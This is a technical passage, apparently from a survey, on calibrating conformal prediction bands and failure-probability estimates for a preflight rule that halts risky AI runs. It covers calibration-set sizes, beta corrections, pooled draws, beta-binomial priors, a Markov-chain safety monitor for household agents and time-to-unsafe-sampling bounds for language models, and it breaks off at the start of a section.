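An operator can check for such gaps by comparing coverage across groups on new cases, but the comparison can mislead when groups are small. If every group has a true coverage of exactly 90% and contributes ten cases, observed coverage will still differ from 90% by about seven percentage points on average.

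Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, suggest training a classifier to predict whether each outcome will fall inside its band. If coverage is 90% for every prompt, no classifier can do better on average than always forecasting 90%. In the example with 1,300 prompts, that constant forecast has an average squared error of 0.090, while a classifier that recognises the two groups and forecasts 99% and 60% has an error of 0.063. The lower error reveals that coverage is uneven. A weak classifier may miss a gap in coverage, but if the operator tests it on cases it was not trained on, only sampling error can make it show a gap that doesn't exist.

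### Regions around individual draws

A single band describes a task poorly when each run either works completely or fails completely. Suppose eight draws score 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.95. A band from the lowest score to the highest includes everything between 0.10 and 0.88, although no draw scored in that range.

Wang and colleagues' method, *probabilistic conformal prediction*, allows gaps in the predicted region. The nonconformity score is the distance from the full run's outcome to the nearest draw. The calibrated distance *r* is again the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score among the past cases, and the region consists of every value within *r* of at least one draw. If *r* is 0.06, the region for these eight draws is 0 to 0.16 and 0.82 to 1. The proof of coverage is unchanged, because the outcome is in the region exactly when its score is at most *r*.

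This method would have no advantage in the running example. A full run that scores 0.09 below its lowest draw is also 0.09 from its nearest draw, so *r* is never smaller than a positive correction to the range from lowest to highest. The largest gap between neighbouring draws is 0.11, so any *r* above 0.055 closes every gap. The method is more useful when scores are clustered, or for predicting several quantities at once, such as the quality and cost of a run.

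The method also benefits from more draws than a preflight usually makes. Wang and colleagues found in their tests that the regions shrank quickly at first as the number of draws grew, then more slowly. The researchers chose 40 draws for a single quantity and 1,000 for two.

In *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the method gives an isolated draw as much space as one in a dense group, and that it produces regions with too many pieces to act on. They group the draws into clusters and fit a region to the spread of each cluster.

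Distances between outputs are harder to define for programs or written answers. For these, *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the number of draws needed to get at least one acceptable output, using the number each past case took. A model estimates the chance *f* that one draw succeeds on a given prompt, and the initial estimate of the number needed is ln α/ln(1 − f), rounded up. For *f* = 0.5 and a 90% target (α = 0.1), that is four draws. A correction calculated from the past cases then increases this number where necessary.

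If the total exceeds the sampling budget, the system abstains. Some abstention is unavoidable at high targets. For example, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, solved only about 85% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark within 25 attempts. The guarantee doesn't identify which output is acceptable, so the method is most useful when something else, such as a set of software tests, can check the candidates.

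### Dividing a sampling budget between prompts

A preflight makes eight draws on every prompt, whether the results are steady or erratic. *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) gives some inputs more draws than others while keeping the average fixed. It uses regions around individual draws.

Suppose that half of all prompts have one cluster of outcomes, and the other half have four equally likely clusters that are far apart. With five draws on a four-cluster prompt, the chance that none lands in the same cluster as the full run is 0.75⁵, or 24%. Averaged over all prompts, the chance is 12%. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so *r* has to be large enough to reach from one cluster to another, which makes the regions huge even for the one-cluster prompts.

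If we instead make two draws on each easy prompt and eight on each hard one, the average is still five, but the chance of missing the right cluster falls to 10% on hard prompts and 5% overall. The distance *r* then only needs to be about as large as a single cluster.

Zheng and Zhu's method, CASA, learns a rule for dividing the draws among cases. It first takes a large pool of draws, usually 100, on each of a set of past inputs, and estimates how coverage and region size would change with the number of draws. It then chooses the rule that gives the smallest average region while meeting the coverage target and staying within the sampling budget. Finally, it calibrates *r* on separate past cases, using the number of draws that the rule assigns to each. The coverage guarantee still holds because the rule is fixed before calibration and applies in the same way to every case.

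They compared CASA with the same number of draws for every input, at an average of five draws:

| Task | Target coverage | Result with CASA |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, average over several problems | 90% | regions 12% smaller |
| Synthetic data, clusters that separate for some inputs | 90% | regions 53% smaller |
| Position of a taxi 300 m further along its route | 90% | regions 37% smaller |
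| Angles in a protein's backbone | 90% | regions 13% smaller |
| Questions about text in photographs | 80% | same size of answer set with 28% fewer draws |

For the synthetic data, CASA used 500 cases to choose the rule and 500 to calibrate, whereas the fixed method calibrated on all 1,000. The results are averages over 100 repetitions. The taxi test used 2,000 trips to choose the rule, 2,000 to calibrate and 3,000 to test, and was repeated for ten random splits of the data. CASA made two draws for taxis on through-roads and up to eight near junctions, where the route could branch. Its coverage was 90.3% to 90.4%. CASA reduced the size of the taxi regions by 32% with an average of three draws, but by only 12% with an average of ten.

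Varying the number of draws didn't help by itself. When Zheng and Zhu assigned the numbers at random on the synthetic data, the regions became 6% larger. As a side effect, CASA also made coverage somewhat more even across inputs on that data, where the average gap between coverage and 90% fell from 8.9 to 7.8 percentage points. But when Zheng and Zhu combined CASA with a method that already adjusts *r* to each input, the regions shrank and the coverage gap grew in all three problems they report, for example from 1.6 to 2.3 points.

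CASA chooses the number of draws before making any, so it can't adjust that number after a surprising first result. It also can't help if the sampling model never produces one of the outcomes that the full run might have. Finally, it needs a large initial pool, which for the questions about photographs was 24 answers to each of 1,500 questions, or 36,000 draws. If CASA saves 28% of five draws per question, an operator would have to handle about 26,000 questions to save as many draws as the pool used.

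## How many past runs does the calibration need?

An operator who has just started recording full runs may have a dozen past cases instead of the 99 in the example. With very few cases, conformal prediction can only return a band that covers the whole scale. With somewhat more, it returns a usable band, but the band's actual coverage can be well below the target.

### The smallest usable set

The calibrated correction is the nonconformity score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among *n* past cases. For a 95% target and 18 cases, the rank is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, rounded up to 19. There is no 19th score, so the correction is infinite. Even the largest past score would be too low a threshold, because the new case has a one in 19 (5.3%) chance of scoring higher than all 18 past cases, which is more than the 5% allowed.

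With 19 past cases, the rank is 19 and the correction is the largest score. A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 cases. In general, *n* must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target. An operator who calibrates the two ends of the band separately and allows a 2.5% miss rate at each end needs at least 39 cases.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but an operator usually calibrates once and then uses the same correction for many prompts. If the 19 past cases happened to be easy, the correction is too small for all of those prompts.

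We can work out how much coverage varies. Suppose that the past cases are independent, come from the same population as future ones, and have no tied scores. Replace each past nonconformity score with the share of the population that scores lower. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, since 30% of cases have a share below 0.3, and so on. If the correction is the *k*-th smallest score, its coverage is the *k*-th smallest of *n* independent uniform numbers. That number is at most *t* exactly when at least *k* of the *n* numbers are:

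P(coverage ≤ t) = sum of C(n, j) · tʲ · (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n

The *k*th smallest of the *n* numbers falls at *t* when one number is at *t*, *k* − 1 are below it and *n* − *k* are above it. The density at *t* is therefore proportional to tᵏ⁻¹(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which makes the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k). Its mean is k/(n + 1), the average coverage from the previous section. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the coverage of a single deployment is one draw from the whole distribution.

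For a 95% target, the three calibration sets below all have an average coverage of exactly 95%:

| Past cases | Score used | Middle 90% of coverages | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest | 85.4% to 99.7% | 13.5% |
| 99 | 95th smallest | 91.0% to 98.0% | 2.5% |
| 999 | 950th smallest | 93.8% to 96.1% | under 1 in a million |

The 13.5% is 0.9¹⁹, the chance that all 19 past scores come from the lowest 90% of the population. Coverage falls below the 95% target in 38% of calibration sets with 19 cases, 44% with 99 and 48% with 999. With more cases, shortfalls are slightly more common but much smaller.

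### Using a higher score

To fix this, the operator can use a higher-ranked score, so that coverage reaches the target with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence, the right rank is the smallest *k* for which at most 5% of the beta distribution lies below the target.

In the running example, the operator has 99 past cases and wants 90% coverage. The usual choice, the 90th smallest score, gives less than 90% coverage in 46% of calibration sets. That share falls to 6.1% with the 94th score and 2.5% with the 95th, so 95% confidence requires the 95th. If the 95th score is 0.14 and the 90th is 0.09, the band widens from 0.40–0.90 to 0.35–0.95, and its average coverage rises to 95%. With 999 cases, the operator needs a smaller adjustment, from the 900th score to about the 915th, which gives an average coverage of about 91.5%.

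The corrected threshold is a one-sided tolerance limit for the nonconformity scores, so calibration again needs at least 59 cases for 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose this repair for engineering models that have little data, and tested it on artificial prediction errors whose true distribution they knew. They calibrated 10,000 times with 100 cases and 10,000 times with 1,000. With 100 cases and a 90% target, the standard method had coverage below 90% about 46% of the time and below 86% about 10% of the time. The corrected method kept coverage above 90% at the chosen 95% confidence. (Their equation for finding the rank appears to contain a misprint. It should set the chance of low coverage to 5%, not 95%.)

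They recommend the method especially for calibrating each group separately, where each group may have few cases. The hard group in the previous section had only 23. Setting the band by the largest of those 23 scores gives only 91% confidence in 90% coverage, so a band with 95% confidence would have to span the whole scale. The operator could accept lower confidence or lower coverage, or collect six more hard cases.

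Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, calls the same correction the Small-Sample Beta Correction and adds a version for a limited number of future cases. If an operator will judge the system on its next 100 runs, the observed coverage can fall short by chance even when the true coverage is high enough. Zwart simulated a million calibration sets of 100 cases each, aiming for 90% confidence that observed coverage on the next 100 cases would be at least 90%. The standard method, which used the 91st smallest score, fell short 41% of the time. The corrected method used the 95th smallest score and fell short 9.6% of the time. A correction based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality used the largest score and fell short 0.04% of the time, far below the 10% allowed.

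Zwart also tested the corrections on Tox21, a set of chemical toxicity tests with twelve outcomes, using 100 random splits of the data. Each prediction is a set of labels that can contain toxic, non-toxic, both or neither. The sets contained 1.41 labels on average with the standard method, 1.54 with the beta correction and 1.78 with the inequality. The beta correction again came much closer to the requested confidence than the standard method did.

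### Measuring how often the rule stops or errs

An operator can't predict from coverage how many runs the system will stop, or how many of those stops will be mistakes. Two rules that each halt a run whenever the lower end of the system's band is below some cut-off can have the same coverage but halt very different numbers of runs.

Zwart's solution is to fix the rule after calibration and then apply it to a separate *audit set*. With 200 audit cases, the results might be:

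| | Full run passed | Full run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule allows the run | 160 | 10 |
| Rule halts the run | 12 | 18 |

If the rule is fixed and the cases are independent, each of these counts follows a binomial distribution, so the operator can use a Clopper–Pearson interval. The rule falsely halts 12 of 200 cases, or 6%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 10%. Of the 30 halts, 12 are mistaken, or 40%, with a much wider interval of 23% to 59%. The operator can fill in the bottom row only by letting the audit runs finish even when the rule would have halted them.

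The calibration cases can't also serve as the audit set. If the correction is the 95th smallest of 99 scores, exactly 95 of those 99 cases fall inside their bands, whatever the true coverage is. The audit intervals also assume that the operator chose the rule and the error to measure before seeing the audit results. Trying ten cut-offs on the audit set and reporting the best one would make the result look too good.

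An operator who can't spare any cases can use *leave-one-out* estimates instead. The operator recalibrates the rule without one past case, applies it to that case, and repeats this for every other case. On one Tox21 outcome, the leave-one-out estimate for one kind of confident error was 7.3% of cases, compared with 7.0% on the audit set. Zwart still recommends leave-one-out only for planning, since it has no exact guarantee.

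If the band is already good enough, an audit may be all the operator needs. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compared an audit with the conformal method on estimates of the states that a simulated oscillator could reach. They allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance that a bound was wrong. With 1,500 fresh simulations, counting the misses gave an average upper bound of 2.3% on the error rate, while the conformal bound was 2.8%. The conformal method requires the user to choose the error level before seeing the data, so to use the observed number of misses, they had to make its bound hold for every possible number at once.

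Such high confidence also takes a lot of calibration data. Dietrich and colleagues needed 1,047 cases to keep coverage within five percentage points of 95%, and 72,347 to keep it within half a point.

### Why 100 prompts with eight draws are not 800 cases

Each past case gives one nonconformity score, no matter how many draws were used to build its band. Extra draws can improve the band, but they don't enlarge the calibration set.

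Draws on the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so one hard prompt sampled eight times can supply eight bad scores. This is a problem if an operator with eight draws on each of 100 past prompts treats all 800 as separate runs. For example, the operator might record how far each draw fell short of a perfect score, then use a high-ranked shortfall as the limit for a run on a new prompt. Each of the 800 draws shares its prompt with seven others, but the new run shares its prompt with none of them, so its score isn't exchangeable with theirs.

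Ramos and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which all the scores from one source are practically identical, so the 800 scores behave like 100. Suppose the operator wants 90% coverage with 95% confidence and applies the beta correction as if there were 800 independent cases. The correction picks about the 735th smallest score, which is effectively the 92nd smallest of 100. Coverage then falls below 90% in 32% of calibration sets instead of the permitted 5%. Real draws on a prompt usually differ somewhat, so the true figure would be between 5% and 32%.

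Pooling does less damage to average coverage. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, prove a lower limit for *K* groups when the groups are exchangeable and so are the observations within each group. If every group has equal weight, average coverage is at least

(1 − α) · K/(K + 1)

For a 95% target, this is 94.1% with 100 prompts but 86.4% with ten. Ten prompts with eight draws each do not meet the 19-case minimum, even though the 77th smallest of their 80 scores is finite. If the draws on each prompt are identical, that score is the largest of ten, and average coverage is 10/11, or 90.9%.

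Published work sometimes pools scores in this way. In *PHDME*, Tan, Givens and colleagues (2026) forecast physical systems, such as a vibrating spring, with a model that gives a different forecast on each run. They make several forecasts for each calibration case, pool all the errors, and use the standard conformal rank for the total. They argue that the forecasts are exchangeable because each uses independent random noise. Independent noise does make repeated forecasts for one case exchangeable, but it doesn't make errors from different cases exchangeable. With many calibration cases, average coverage would fall only slightly, but the number of pooled errors would still make the threshold look more reliable than it is.

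Lee and colleagues' method, *hierarchical conformal prediction*, restores the full average guarantee. It gives each past prompt a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its draws, and puts the remaining 1/(K + 1) on an infinite score that stands for the new prompt. The threshold is the smallest score at which the total weight reaches 1 − α. With 100 prompts, eight draws each and a 95% target, the threshold is the 768th smallest score, whereas simple pooling would use the 761st. The method needs at least 19 prompts for a finite threshold at 95%, no matter how many draws each prompt has.

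A simpler solution is to pick one draw at random from each prompt and calibrate on those 100 scores. If the prompts are independent, the beta distribution applies exactly. But the threshold depends on which draws the operator picks, and most of the data goes unused. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, 2018) recommend repeating the random choice many times and combining the results. Lee and colleagues show that with many repetitions this is nearly the same as their own method.

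In 500 simulations with an 80% target, Lee and colleagues compared these approaches on small and larger calibration sets:

| Calibration data | Pooled | One per group | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups of 2 | 76.6% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| 50 groups of 5 | 79.5% | 80.5% | 81.3% |

The hierarchical method's intervals were too wide with ten groups, because the infinite score had one-eleventh of the weight. They were 24% wider than the pooled intervals, compared with 4% wider with 50 groups.

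It also ignores any draws already made on the new prompt. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses about half of those draws to adjust the prediction to the new group and adds the rest to the calibration data. The method calibrates on past groups with more observations than the new one, so a preflight with eight draws would need past prompts with at least nine runs each. The procedure in the previous section already uses the new prompt's draws to build its band and needs only one full run per past prompt.

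For calibration, running new prompts is generally better than rerunning old ones. The new prompts should also differ substantially from each other, because 100 slight variations on one request may provide little more information than a single case.

### Cases needed

The table gives the smallest number of independent past cases that allows a finite threshold. When a confidence level is stated, this number is the smallest *n* for which (target coverage)ⁿ is at most one minus the confidence. Coverage of 95% with 95% confidence requires 59 cases, which means 472 preflight draws and 59 full runs.

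The bands can be very wide at these minimums because the threshold is the largest past score, so one unusual run can determine the width of every future band. To use the second-largest score instead, the operator needs 93 cases for 95% coverage at 95% confidence.

| Target coverage | On average | With 90% confidence | With 95% confidence | With 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
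| 90% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

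## Can past runs give a failure probability for one prompt?

A conformal band gives a range for the score of the next run, but the preflight rule requires a probability of failure. Past cases can supply one, but it is normally an average over prompts that look alike to the operator. Making the estimate more specific to a single prompt requires extra assumptions.

### A set of outcomes is not a probability

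Suppose an operator records only whether each past full run passed or failed, and assigns a nonconformity score of 0 to a pass and 1 to a failure. With 99 past cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If ten or more full runs failed, the prediction is "pass or fail". If nine or fewer failed, the threshold is 0 and the prediction is "pass", whether there were nine failures or none.

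Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that some published safety certificates mistook such a set for a confidence interval. In their example, which has only two past runs, the rule predicts "pass or fail" if both runs failed and "pass" otherwise. For any level *E* chosen in advance, conformal theory guarantees that the set has coverage of at least 1 − *E* with probability at least *E*². If *E* is 0.9, the coverage is at least 10% with probability at least 81%.

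Suppose one past run passed and the other failed, so the rule predicts "pass". This prediction's coverage is 1 − *p*. The 81% confidence level applies across all repetitions, including those where the rule predicts "pass or fail", so a "pass" prediction doesn't give 81% confidence that *p* is at most 90%. If *p* is 95%, the rule predicts "pass" in only 9.75% of repetitions, each time with coverage of 5%, which is too low. The rule still meets its confidence level, but only because both past runs fail in the other 90.25% and it then predicts "pass or fail", which can't be wrong but is useless.

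Coppola and Mazo find this mistake in three 2024 papers on robots and other controlled systems, by Lin and Bansal, by Chilakamarri and colleagues, and by Vincent and colleagues. Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary binomial intervals instead.

They are right about what the theorem proves, but their example doesn't show that the bound is wrong, because any confidence interval sometimes misses. One possible rule is "report 0 to 90%, unless both runs failed, and then report 0 to 100%". If *p* is at most 90%, this range always contains it. If *p* is higher, the range contains it only when both runs fail, which has probability p², or more than 81%. The rule therefore gives a valid 81% confidence interval, though one that is wider than necessary. When neither run fails, its upper limit is 90%, while the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at the same confidence is 56%.

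With more data, an operator who sets the conformal level to match the observed number of failures gets exactly the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, such as 60% for two failures in eight. The binomial formula makes that limit valid. The conformal theorem can't justify it, because the theorem requires the level to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Coppola and Mazo don't rule out estimating a failure probability with another conformal method.

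### Counting what happened to similar prompts

The simplest way to get a probability is to group past cases by the number of failed draws and count how many full runs failed in each group. Here are 400 invented past cases, with 95% Wilson intervals:

| Failed draws in eight | Past cases | Full runs that failed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 12 | 5% | 2.9% to 8.5% |
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 12.5% | 6.9% to 21.5% |
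| 2 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10.5% to 34.8% |
| 3 or 4 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 24.6% to 57.7% |
| 5 or more | 10 | 7 | 70% | 39.7% to 89.2% |

Two of the eight draws for the prompt in the running example failed, so its estimated failure probability is 20%, with an interval from 10.5% to 34.8%. The eight draws alone gave an interval from 7% to 59%. The cheap model doesn't have to fail as often as the deployed one, because the table contains direct counts of the deployed model's failures.

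However, the narrower interval is for the average failure probability of prompts with two failed draws, and the individual prompts can differ greatly. Grouping by task type as well might reveal those differences. As with grouped conformal bands, finer groups contain fewer cases, and the operator must choose the groups before looking at the outcomes.

Grouping also works when the prediction is a continuous number. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, 2025) use a network to predict from recent camera images whether a vehicle will be safe some steps later. They adjust the network's raw probabilities to match observed frequencies, then sort the predictions into bins with equal numbers of cases. For one network looking 60 steps ahead in a racing game, the adjustment cut the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 7.2 percentage points to 0.8.

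They then compute an error bound for each bin. They resample the bin's cases many times, with repeats allowed, and record the gap between the average prediction and the observed share of safe outcomes in each resample. They rank these gaps and use one near the top as the bound, with the exact rank set by the usual conformal formula. In three driving and balancing tasks, the 95% bounds contained the actual gap on test data 96% to 99% of the time on average. The bounds averaged 4 to 9 percentage points.

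This guarantee covers another resample from the same bin, not new cases, so it shares the bootstrap's weakness. Suppose a bin contains 40 cases with a predicted safety of 98%, and all 40 turned out safe. Every resample then has a two-point gap between the predicted and observed safety rates, so the bound is two points. But 40 safe cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.2%, which would put the prediction off by about five points. A binomial interval on the bin's count avoids this and is easier to compute.

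### Learning a prior from past prompts

A *beta-binomial model* uses all past prompts together, whereas grouping treats a prompt with two failed draws as unrelated to one with three. The model assumes that each prompt has its own failure probability, that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, and that the draws on each prompt are independent. The fitted beta distribution is then used as the prior for the next prompt's failure probability.

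An operator can fit it from the halt rates of past preflights. If *m* is their average, *n* the number of draws per prompt and *v* the variance of the true failure probabilities, then

variance of halt rates = m(1 − m)/n + (1 − 1/n) · v

The first term is the variance chance would produce if every prompt failed equally often. Suppose the 400 past halt rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points. Chance alone would give 10.6 points, so the prompts must differ in how often they fail, and solving the equation gives *v* = 0.015. The beta distribution with this mean and variance has a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1 = 5, which makes it Beta(0.5, 4.5). Under this prior, about 23% of prompts fail less than 1% of the time, and 1.5% fail more than half the time.

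After *k* failures in eight draws, the estimate is (0.5 + k)/13. This is a weighted average of the prompt's own halt rate, with weight 8/13, and the overall rate of 10%, with weight 5/13. The estimate is 19% for the running example and 4% for a clean preflight. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*.

The prior makes a large difference with so few draws. In the running example, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from about 4% to 44%, compared with 7.5% to 60% under a uniform prior. The chance that *p* is below 0.25 is 74%, up from 40% under the uniform prior. After a clean preflight, the 95% upper limit is 14.5%, compared with 31.2% for the exact bound without a prior.

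If the prior is right, shrinkage reduces average squared error over many prompts, but it underestimates the failure rates of the worst ones. A prompt that fails 60% of the time gets an average estimate of 41%. An operator who mainly worries about the worst prompts may not want this trade-off.

The shape of the prior can also be wrong. Suppose that 90% of prompts fail 6% of the time and the other 10% fail 46% of the time. The mean is again 10% and the spread is nearly the same as for Beta(0.5, 4.5), so the fit would look fine on those two measures. The correct estimates are different:

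| Failed draws in eight | Estimate from Beta(0.5, 4.5) | Correct estimate with two kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 34.6% | 45.1% |

The beta model is too optimistic about both clean preflights and bad ones. The operator can detect this by comparing how many past preflights had zero, one, two and more failures with the model's predicted counts.

Shrinkage misleads most when the operator knows something that the prior ignores. If a prompt asks for a kind of task that usually fails 40% of the time, its estimate shouldn't be pulled towards 10%, and a prior fitted only to that kind of task would do better. A prior fitted to the cheap model's draws also describes that model rather than the deployed one. In the grouped table, prompts with three or four failed draws went on to fail 40% of the time, while the beta estimates are 27% and 35%. With only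 30 such cases, the gap could be chance, or the deployed model could be worse than the cheap one at hard prompts.

### Reading a conformal band backwards

The earlier bands started from a chosen probability and gave a range of scores. An operator with a pass mark of 0.60 wants the reverse, the probability of scoring below that mark. Trying many coverage levels to find the band that ends exactly at the pass mark may not be enough to give this probability.

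This fails because each coverage level has its own correction. Suppose the 90% band is 0.50 to 0.80 before correction, and its correction moves each end inward by 0.02. Suppose the 80% band is 0.53 to 0.77 before correction, and its correction moves each end outward by 0.01. Both corrected bands run from 0.52 to 0.78, so we can't tell whether to give that range a probability of 80% or 90%.

*Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) solves this by correcting probabilities instead of scores. The method starts with a model that forecasts the whole distribution of a run's final score. For each past case, it finds the actual score's level, which is the fraction of the forecast distribution below that score. A score above only 10% of the distribution has a level of 0.10.

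For a new run, the operator finds the forecast probability of a score below the pass mark, then counts the past runs that scored below that same level of their own forecasts. Suppose the pass mark is 0.60 and the forecast gives a 25% chance of a lower score, but 40 of 99 past runs scored below the 25% level of their own forecasts. The forecasts were too optimistic, and the corrected failure probability is between 40/100 and 41/100.

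Guyer and Dietterich tested the method on a small battle in the video game StarCraft 2 and on the control of tamarisk, an invasive tree, along a river network. They simulated 10,000 episodes of each, using 2,500 to train the forecaster, 2,500 to calibrate it and 5,000 to test it. At every step, the method estimated the chance that the final reward would fall in a target range. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 1.3 percentage points for StarCraft and 0.4 for tamarisk. They didn't test the forecaster without calibration, so we can't tell how much of this accuracy came from calibration.

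Their theorem also overstates what the method can do for prompts of different kinds. The proof treats the level of the pass mark as fixed, but that level depends on the new run's forecast. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and their runs always land in the upper half of the forecast, while runs on hard prompts always land in the lower half. If every level is equally common overall, the correction changes nothing. When the pass mark is at the 10% level for an easy prompt and the 40% level for a hard one, the method reports failure chances of 10% and 40%, but the true chances are 0 and 80%. An operator therefore needs to check the probabilities on separate cases, as the StarCraft and tamarisk tests did.

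### Ranking a full run among its draws

A preflight has eight draws and no explicit forecast. Wang, Tzeng and colleagues (2026) designed a similar correction for this situation in *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*. Their method ranks each past outcome among its own draws, then gives the new prompt's draws unequal weights to reflect those ranks. Before that, it can use separate past cases to shift and stretch the draws to remove a consistent bias.

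In the running example, the two scores below the pass mark have a combined weight of 2/8 before calibration. Suppose that 29 of 99 past full runs scored below their second-lowest draw, and nine scored above their highest. The formula adds one to each count and leaves out the runs above the highest draw, so the failure probability becomes

(29 + 1)/(99 − 9 + 1) = 30/91, or 33%

If the full runs had been exchangeable with their draws, about 22 of the 99 would have scored below the second-lowest draw. More than 22 did, which shows that the draws overstated how well the full runs would score, so the correction raises the estimate above 25%.

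The weighted distribution has no probability outside the range of the draws, so if all eight draws pass, the estimated failure probability is zero, whatever the past cases look like. Wang, Tzeng and colleagues offer a smoothed version that replaces each draw with a small bell curve. With a pass mark of 0.45, below every score in the example, smoothing equally weighted draws would give a failure probability of about 7%. But that figure comes mostly from the assumed width of the bell curves. The grouped table gives a better answer for clean preflights, because it counts how many of them led to failures.

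The formal guarantee is about the rank of the next outcome, averaged over cases. It doesn't ensure that the distribution is right for a particular prompt. It also applies to a randomised version of the correction, not exactly to the weighted distribution an operator would use.

The tests used simulations and weather forecasts with 50 to 100 draws per case. In one simulation, the forecasts were bell curves but the true outcomes were skewed. The average coverage error of the predicted quantiles fell from 7.6 percentage points to 1.2, while shifting and stretching alone left it at about 7.

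Rainfall forecasts for southwestern Taiwan improved as much by this measure, from 9.8 points to about one. But the forecast probabilities of more than 10, 20 or 40 mm of rain hardly improved. Their skill score, which compares their squared error with that of always forecasting the historical frequency, changed by less than 0.03 at each threshold and fell slightly at 40 mm. A failure probability is likewise the chance of crossing one threshold, so better calibration of the whole distribution may not help a preflight much.

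### Following a run from state to state

The methods so far use only the final outcome of each past run. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) also use the steps in between. They describe the state at each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. They then count how often each state leads to another in recorded runs. These counts give a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.

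The chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state follows from the step probabilities. Suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on finishes safely 70% of the time and walks away 30% of the time. Once away, it returns 80% of the time and stays away too long, which is unsafe, 20% of the time. Let *h* be the risk in the kitchen and *g* the risk when the robot is away:

h = 0.3g and g = 0.8h + 0.2

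Solving these gives a risk of 7.9% in the kitchen and 26.3% away from it. A monitor that requires at least a 90% chance of staying safe would let the robot cook but intervene when it leaves the kitchen.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs and tested the monitor on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older model. It could stop the run or warn the agent and let it reconsider:

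| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest setting prevented most unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work. Warnings kept about 80% of the completed tasks and removed about two-thirds of the unsafe runs.

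In a driving simulator, the monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven test scenarios. On separate safe drives, it gave no false alarms when set to warn if the estimated chance of safety fell below 30%. Raising that threshold to 50% caused false alarms on 75% of the safe drives, and raising it to 70% caused them on every drive. These results show that the estimates can rank risks usefully, but an operator would have to check separately whether runs with an estimated 70% chance of safety stay safe 70% of the time.

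Thirty runs are too few for a formal guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that estimating the model's true risk to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving tasks. The household tasks need from 530 to about 100,000, under a stricter guarantee that also allows for transitions absent from the records. ProbGuard allows for these by adding one imaginary observation of every possible transition, which can make rarely visited states look riskier than they are. For example, if a state has four possible next states and the robot has visited it five times without danger, the estimated chance of moving straight to an unsafe state is still 1/9.

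More runs don't help if the chain's states leave out something that affects the risk. A robot that has already forgotten the stove twice may be more likely to forget it again, but the chain gives it the same risk as a robot that has never forgotten it. This is because the chain assumes that risk depends only on the current state. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name this assumption as a main threat to their results, and their sample-size calculation doesn't account for the error it can cause.

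### How many draws until the first failure?

Very rare failures cause a different problem, because most past prompts never produce one within a reasonable number of draws. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many draws a prompt takes to produce a failure. This number, the *time-to-unsafe-sampling* or *T*, includes the first answer that a checker labels unsafe. If the third answer is the first unsafe one, *T* is 3.

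If draws are independent and each is unsafe with probability *p*, then *T* and *p* carry the same information. If *p* = 1%, the first ten draws are all safe 90.4% of the time. *T* is still defined when draws affect each other, for example when an attacker revises a prompt after each refusal, but no single failure probability describes such a sequence.

The aim is to give each new prompt a lower bound *L* such that *T* is at least *L* for 90% of prompts. A bound of 11 means the first ten draws should be safe. A model trained on past prompts predicts the bound from the text alone, so the new prompt needs no draws.

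#### Calibrating with unfinished counts

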